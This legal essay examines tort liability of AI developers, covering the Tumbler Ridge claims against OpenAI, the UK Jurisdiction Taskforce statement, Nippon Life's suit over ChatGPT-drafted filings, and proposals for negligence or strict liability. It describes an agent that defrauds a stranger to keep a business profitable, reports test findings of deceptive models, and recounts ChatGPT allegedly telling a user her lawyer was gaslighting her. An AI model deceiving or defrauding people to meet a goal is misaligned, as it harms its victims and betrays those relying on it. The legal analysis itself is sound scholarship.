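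OpenAI's answer is correct about the license, but the reasons for the therapist's duty may apply without one. A therapist has special access to a patient's intentions, training in judging them, and a continuing relationship with the patient. OpenAI allegedly had access to the user's intentions and employees who had judged them dangerous. It is much less clear that a company that closes a user's account has a relationship with that user like a clinic's with a patient. These arguments do not depend on how many people might sue.

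The number and identity of the possible victims may still matter. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim that a county should have given warnings before releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood. He killed one soon after his release. The court distinguished *Tarasoff*, where the patient had threatened an identifiable woman, and doubted that general warnings would make people safer. Whether Van Rootselaar's messages pointed to a school or to particular people could therefore be important. Her conversations with ChatGPT contain thousands of messages, and OpenAI is trying to keep them sealed.

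The claimants, however, allege that particular employees knew of a danger from a particular user, which is a narrower claim than that a developer should answer for every violent person who uses its model. *Hamilton* left room for this kind of claim against a gun manufacturer that kept supplying a suspect distributor. In OpenAI's favor, it stopped supplying the user when it closed the account. Stacey is asking the court also to require a warning, and so faces Cardozo's distinction in *Moch* between launching a harm and refusing to prevent one. The second account partly answers this objection, since a court could see it as a renewed supply that a more careful company would have stopped.

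A duty to warn would also affect users who never intended to hurt anyone. If every alarming conversation could lead to a lawsuit, a company would have a strong reason to report far too many people, which would intrude on their privacy and waste police time. This objection is serious, but it concerns the burden of the precaution more than indeterminate liability. A court could reduce the burden by requiring a report only when reviewers actually conclude that a threat is credible and serious, as these claimants say reviewers did.

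Causation would remain an obstacle even if the judge found a duty, because the claimants would have to show that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. OpenAI had already argued in September that much of the evidence on causation was in British Columbia, with the police, mental health providers and school officials (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). If the police had little power to act on the messages, or would have done nothing, the claims could fail on causation without a ruling that OpenAI owed the victims no duty of care.

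### The English legal statement

In most cases of misuse, there will be no specific warning about the user. English lawyers have considered how far a developer should be responsible in such cases. On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on liability for AI harms that nobody deliberately caused. The Taskforce is a group of judges, barristers and academics supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales. Its views do not bind any court, but lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect them to be highly influential.

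The Taskforce thinks the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI, and that a developer's duty will depend heavily on what the system is for. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary on the Taskforce's statement, the developer of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. With so many possible uses, it may be difficult to show that any particular one was foreseeable.

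The radiology example is close to *MacPherson*. The tool has an obvious purpose, the likely victim is a patient whose scan it reads, and the radiologist may have no practical way to catch the mistake. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) notes that the drafters cite *Hollis v Dow Corning*, a Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant, to show how responsibility can be divided between a doctor and a supplier. The patient may also have a simpler claim against the hospital, which cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. A hospital trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer, who could end up paying even if the patient never sued them.

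A developer can foresee some of the harms a general-purpose model will cause, even though the model has a wide range of uses. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen harm of that general kind, not whether it could have predicted the exact sequence of events. A developer can foresee, for example, that some users will ask about doses of medicines and act on wrong answers. If its own tests show that the model helps people break into computer systems, it knows of that danger too. The Taskforce's conclusion is compatible with this because it covers only uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

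The phrase "insufficiently tested" could refer to a failure by either the deployer or the developer. If a hospital uses a general model on scans without testing it, there is a good case for placing responsibility on the hospital. But the phrase should not protect a developer that neglected to test for a danger other developers routinely look for. Otherwise a developer could reduce its liability by learning less, as Nycal complained that auditors could.

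Software updates raise a similar problem. The Taskforce suggests that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to address risks, which could discourage developers from issuing them. A&O Shearman acknowledges this incentive but thinks the risks of not updating outweigh it, because a developer that leaves a known fault in place makes injuries more likely and may breach any duty a court finds. That is probably right where the fault is serious, but it is less reassuring where injury is unlikely and the developer has some hope of owing no duty.

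### Knives and misuse

The Taskforce is more protective of developers when someone deliberately misuses a system. It accepts that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" if the developer released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. It calls such liability "not impossible" but expects it to be rare. The maker of a general-purpose system may know that people will misuse it, but a knife manufacturer also knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the resulting principle that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" for liability.

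The comparison works for ordinary misuse. Almost any useful tool can help a criminal, and a developer liable for every fraud or threatening letter written with its model would in effect be insuring the public against crime. A&O Shearman objects that the consequences of misusing an AI model may be far more serious and widespread, and cites security agencies' warnings that new models could greatly increase cybersecurity threats. An attacker with a knife can injure only the people within reach, while software that finds a flaw in one hospital's computers may find the same flaw in hundreds of other hospitals.

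Greater scale makes precautions more valuable, which is a reason to demand more care, but it also makes the possible liability larger and harder to estimate, which is the concern behind Cardozo's warning. Control is a better reason to distinguish AI from the knife. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, monitor accounts and withdraw access, whereas a manufacturer cannot take back a knife or watch its owner use it. The Taskforce's general conclusion allows for this difference, since it makes an exception for an obviously dangerous system and for a person who had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The exception would help the Tumbler Ridge claimants more than the knife comparison would help OpenAI. It fits less well when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer then gives up most of its control and can take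 care mainly when deciding whether to publish.

The Taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting on its own, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This view is broader than its cautious position on misuse, which makes sense because no independent wrongdoer has intervened. The distinction may be hard to apply, however, when a user gives an agent a vague instruction and the agent chooses a harmful way to carry it out. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

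A&O Shearman argues that English courts are very reluctant to recognize a duty to "an indeterminate class," so a duty on general-purpose developers for misuse will still be very rare. That prediction is fair for misuse, because courts already hesitate to hold one person liable for another's crime, but refusing a duty whenever the class is indeterminate would be a poor general rule for bodily injury. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty to the ultimate consumer, whoever that turned out to be. The firm also cites *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal let a widow pursue a claim against a company involved in selling an old ship for scrap, after her husband died working on it in a Bangladeshi yard. The judges held only that a duty was arguable, but they did so even though the company could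 not have named the workers in advance.

Developers would still have other defenses if courts recognized a duty more readily. A&O Shearman points out that most established providers have extensive safeguards, which may show that they took reasonable care. A claimant must also prove that better safeguards would have prevented the injury, which is hard if the wrongdoer could have found the same help elsewhere. A court can use these requirements to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, whereas a ruling that no duty exists protects both.

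The drawback is the expense of litigation. Bambauer observed that courts can dismiss a claim early if there was no duty, but that deciding breach and causation often requires internal documents, expert evidence and a trial. A developer with a great many users might have to defend many weak claims before it could show that it had been careful. That expense is a reason to dismiss claims that identify no danger the developer should have known about and no precaution it should have taken, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a claim that identifies both.

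## Financial loss to strangers from AI output

People who lose only money to AI errors start from a weaker position than people who are physically hurt, because they face the rules that defeated Ultramares. One way around those rules is to allege a tort other than negligence, as Nippon Life Insurance Company of America did in March 2026 when it sued OpenAI over court papers that a ChatGPT user had filed against it.

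### An insurer sues OpenAI

According to Nippon Life's (2026) complaint in federal court in Chicago, Graciela Dela Torre sued the company over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which a judge denied. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited a case that does not exist. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

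The complaint accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, aiding Dela Torre's abuse of the legal process, and practicing law without a license, but it does not allege negligence. Under Illinois law, a claimant alleging interference must show that the defendant knew of a valid contract and intentionally and unjustifiably induced someone to break it, causing a loss. Abuse of process requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of court procedures.

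In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill," according to a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports a further argument, that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent required for the claims of interference and aiding an abuse of process. Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model and knew of the conversations because it monitors them. The case was still pending in October, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion had appeared by early December.

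Cardozo's limits on negligence do not apply to these claims. For interference, the intent requirement limits liability in a similar way, because someone who deliberately induces a breach of contract already knows of the contract and the other party to it. A negligence claim by Nippon Life would probably fail because its loss was purely economic and it had no relationship with OpenAI. Section 552 of the Restatement would not help either, since it protects people who rely on false information, and Nippon Life paid lawyers to oppose what ChatGPT wrote rather than relying on it.

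The difficulty for Nippon Life is proving knowledge and intent. It cites *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's rules. The maker of such a program can hardly deny knowing its purpose, but ChatGPT drafts all kinds of documents, and very few of them break a contract. Nippon Life's better evidence is the conversation in which Dela Torre allegedly described the settlement. But if everything a user types counts as the developer's knowledge, OpenAI "knows" about a vast number of contracts that none of its employees has heard of, and the knowledge requirement would do little to limit liability.

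The licensing claim does not depend on knowledge of the settlement. But Kalish points out that Nippon Life based the claim on a statute written for unlicensed individuals, not on the 1917 Illinois act that bars corporations from providing legal services.

### Who makes a chatbot's statement?

A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so a court hearing a complaint that a chatbot said something false must first decide whose statement it was. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to count as "making a statement" to a chatbot's users. The more likely defendant is the business that uses the chatbot, for example to answer its customers. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* describes the question as whether a person or company adopted, authorized or held out the output.

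A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

A provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed the output. It may still make implied claims of its own about how well it tested the tool or how accurate the tool is. Deceit is harder to establish because it requires a human who knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and who intended someone to act on it. Nobody needs to have read the particular output, but people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or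 deploying it.

This is sensible when a business puts its own name on a chatbot that runs on someone else's model, since the business chose the task and can check the answers. It is less convincing for a service such as ChatGPT, where the developer is also the deployer. Disclaimers also work poorly for strangers, because a user may copy the answer into an email to a lender who never sees the warning. That lender would be worse off than Ultramares, which at least had a certificate that the auditors had plainly issued.

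### The fraudulent agent and the parrot

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, describes a case in which the lack of a duty seems much harder to defend. A user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. The developer had carelessly failed to test the agent for such behavior. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should obviously be liable, but under Ultramares it is not, because the victim's loss is purely economic and the victim has no special relationship with the developer. It makes no difference that the agent acted as well as spoke, since the US Supreme Court held in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927) that a dry dock that had carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller was not liable to the people who had chartered the boat and lost the use of it.

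He illustrates the problem with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and starts saying intelligent-sounding things about the markets, and a listener loses money buying stock based on what it says. The trainer is not liable, even if the loss was entirely foreseeable. Existing law treats the parrot and the fraudulent agent alike, though most people would see a great difference between them.

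The comparison is a good criticism of the law, but it does not help much in deciding how far a new duty should extend. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss as far too broad. He also rejects a general duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud, because a programmer could then be sued for teaching coding to a youth who later used it to cheat people. He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. Liability would still require negligence, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would not have to pay for a fraud that happened anyway.

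Ramakrishnan gives four grounds for this duty. One is that many developers promised governments that they would guard against such behavior, and should not now be able to deny that responsibility. Most victims will not have relied on these promises or even heard of them. He answers that governments obtained the promises partly to protect potential victims, and may have held back from regulating because of them. This is the weakest of his grounds, because it does not apply to developers that promised nothing, and it gives developers a reason to promise less.

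He also argues that courts have created new torts when the law fell behind widely shared moral views, as they did with privacy, and that most people would probably agree that developers have a duty here. Another argument is that courts have been more willing to protect people from economic loss when they are especially vulnerable to the defendant and dependent on its care. This is more persuasive, and it answers Goldberg's argument that lenders could have bargained for protection, because the target of an AI fraud cannot negotiate with a developer whose involvement they don't know about.

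The remaining ground is that the developer has an unusually close relationship to the fraud because it made both the agent and the agent's tendency to defraud. Ramakrishnan finds support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a charitable foundation pursue a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded the foundation. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behavior, that he was at special risk of committing fraud. Judge Madeline Singas dissented, arguing that the loss was purely economic and that the usual rule should bar the claim.

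*Moore* shows that the court that decided *Ultramares* will sometimes hold a careless company responsible for a fraud it did not commit. But the case concerned one employee with a worrying history. The closest AI equivalent is a developer that releases a model after its own tests show that the model defrauds people. Ramakrishnan relies on more general evidence that advanced models have behaved deceptively in tests, which makes fraud foreseeable but is weaker evidence about any one model. A rule that required specific warning signs would again reward developers for not looking for them, so the words "should have known" would matter a great deal.

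### Is the proposed duty bounded?

The duty Ramakrishnan proposes is much narrower than a duty to avoid all careless misstatements. Only people whom the agent deceived could claim, and each could recover only what the deception cost. But a developer releasing an agent cannot say how many people the agent will deceive or how much they will lose. A developer that runs the model itself can at least limit how long the fraud continues by shutting the agent down.

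Cardozo allowed an equally unknown class of people to sue the auditors only for dishonesty. The duty Ramakrishnan proposes would apply to developers who were merely careless, so it would bring back some liability for a "thoughtless slip or blunder," although only where the result was as serious as fraud.

Ramakrishnan himself sees a risk of indeterminate liability if the duty extends to victims who had no good reason to believe the agent. He thinks the case for a duty is strong where the agent's behavior meets every requirement of deceit, including the victim's reasonable reliance, and calls the other cases more difficult. Requiring reasonable reliance usefully excludes people who risk their savings on an obviously absurd message, but it does not reduce the number of people a convincing agent can reach, and agents are becoming more convincing.

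It is also hard to tell an AI's fraud from its mistakes. Chatbots often confidently state things they have no basis for, such as the nonexistent case in Dela Torre's filing. If courts treated each such statement as a fraudulent "pretense of knowledge," in Cardozo's phrase, many ordinary errors would count as fraud, and the "concentric circles" he wanted to keep apart would merge again. A court could avoid this by requiring evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal by deceiving someone, for instance in its recorded reasoning or in a series of lies tailored to one victim.

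### An example with wrong tax advice

An example with invented numbers shows which losses are indeterminate and which are only large. From January to March, a developer's chatbot wrongly tells small-business owners that they can deduct a certain expense. Two thousand follow the advice, and each underpays $15,000 in tax. Each then loses $4,000, made up of a 20 percent penalty of $3,000 and $1,000 in interest and accountants' fees, for a total of $8 million. The unpaid tax is not a loss, because they owed it all along. Fifty of the businesses have already spent the $15,000 and fail when the tax bill arrives. They owe lenders and suppliers an average of $200,000 per business, or another $10 million in total.

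The users' losses are large but not very indeterminate. The developer knows how many people use its chatbot and can estimate how many ask about tax. Penalties and interest follow set rules, so it can also estimate a typical loss. The wrong answers stop when it corrects the error, although some users may reuse a saved answer the following year. If two million people had followed the advice, their losses would be $8 billion, but the developer could still have estimated them the same way. The losses would be much harder to estimate if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, because it would not know how many people were using it.

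The creditors' losses are indeterminate in amount, time and class, the three respects Cardozo named. The developer does not know who lends to its users, or how much. New lenders may also appear months after it has corrected the error, since the unpaid tax remains hidden until someone checks the return. The losses would be just as indeterminate if only one business had failed, owing $10,000. The creditors would have difficulty recovering under every test of auditors' liability, because they did not rely on the chatbot's advice and probably never saw it.

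The answer could change if a user tells the chatbot that she needs a tax estimate to get a $50,000 loan from a particular bank, and then gives the bank the result. An auditor who knew this would owe the bank a duty under section 552. The developer's duty depends on whether the contents of a conversation count as its knowledge, which is also at issue in Nippon Life's lawsuit. Unlike an auditor, the developer usually cannot charge more for the risk, because the chatbot answers automatically for a fixed subscription fee. But the developer could program the chatbot to add a warning or decline to answer when a user mentions a lender. New York courts would probably still reject the bank's claim, because the developer had no dealings with the bank.

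Even though their losses are fairly predictable, the users would still need to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable despite any warnings. The duty Ramakrishnan proposes would not help them, because the wrong advice was a mistake, not fraud.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

A developer may be unable to pay a liability even if it can estimate it. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence then gives the developer better incentives than strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a disaster that does $200 billion of harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of the disaster, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent.

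The developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability its expected loss is $50 million with the basic program and $25 million with the advanced one. Upgrading would cost $40 million and save only $25 million, so the developer would choose the basic program. Under negligence, it would not be liable if a court accepted the advanced program as reasonable care. Upgrading would then save the full $50 million, so the developer would upgrade.

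His numbers also show the limits of the argument. The comprehensive program is easily the best for society, because it reduces the expected harm from $1 billion to $200 million and costs only $150 million more than the advanced one. But if courts required it, the developer would do better to keep the basic program and risk bankruptcy than to spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks liability is not enough by itself, and he wants independent experts or regulators to check developers' safety work in advance, partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

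Gabriel Weil, another law professor, prefers strict liability combined with punitive damages, which he defends in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. No developer could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so Weil would have courts charge for the risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accident reveals that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that its developer is worth $50 billion. The developer could never have paid the other $950 billion, so a court could add one ten-thousandth of that amount, $95 million, to the compensation for the accident.

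This deals with insolvency more directly than negligence does, because the developer pays for the risk while it still has money. But a court must estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened, so the punitive damages would be much harder to predict than the compensation. Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would discourage useful activity, since a developer captures only part of the benefit its model brings to others. Bishop made a similar point about people who produce information. Strict liability by itself also would not help the creditors in the tax example. They would not have to prove carelessness, but their main obstacle is that their loss is purely economic.

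Insurance can help a developer pay damages, and Weil would have legislators require it for dangerous systems. But insurers prefer independent risks, and an error in a widely used model can harm many users at once. If 2,000 users each had a separate 1 percent chance of receiving bad advice, an insurer could expect about 20 claims and would rarely see more than 35. If they all used a model with a 1 percent chance of containing an error that affected every user, the average would still be 20, but the insurer would face either no claims or 2,000. Capping the policy's payout would make the insurer's liability determinate, but the developer or the victims would bear any losses above the cap.

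The European Union limits liability mainly by the kind of loss. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. The UK's strict liability rules, by contrast, generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, as SCL notes. The EU directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Pure economic loss alone is not grounds for a claim. Most claims expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but the directive does not limit the number of claimants. It also drops an option in the 1985 rules that let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect.

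The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. On December 5 they did not yet cover any AI system. Even once they apply, they will not cover the business owners' penalties in the tax example or the creditors' unpaid loans. Both groups would have to rely on contract or each country's own negligence law.
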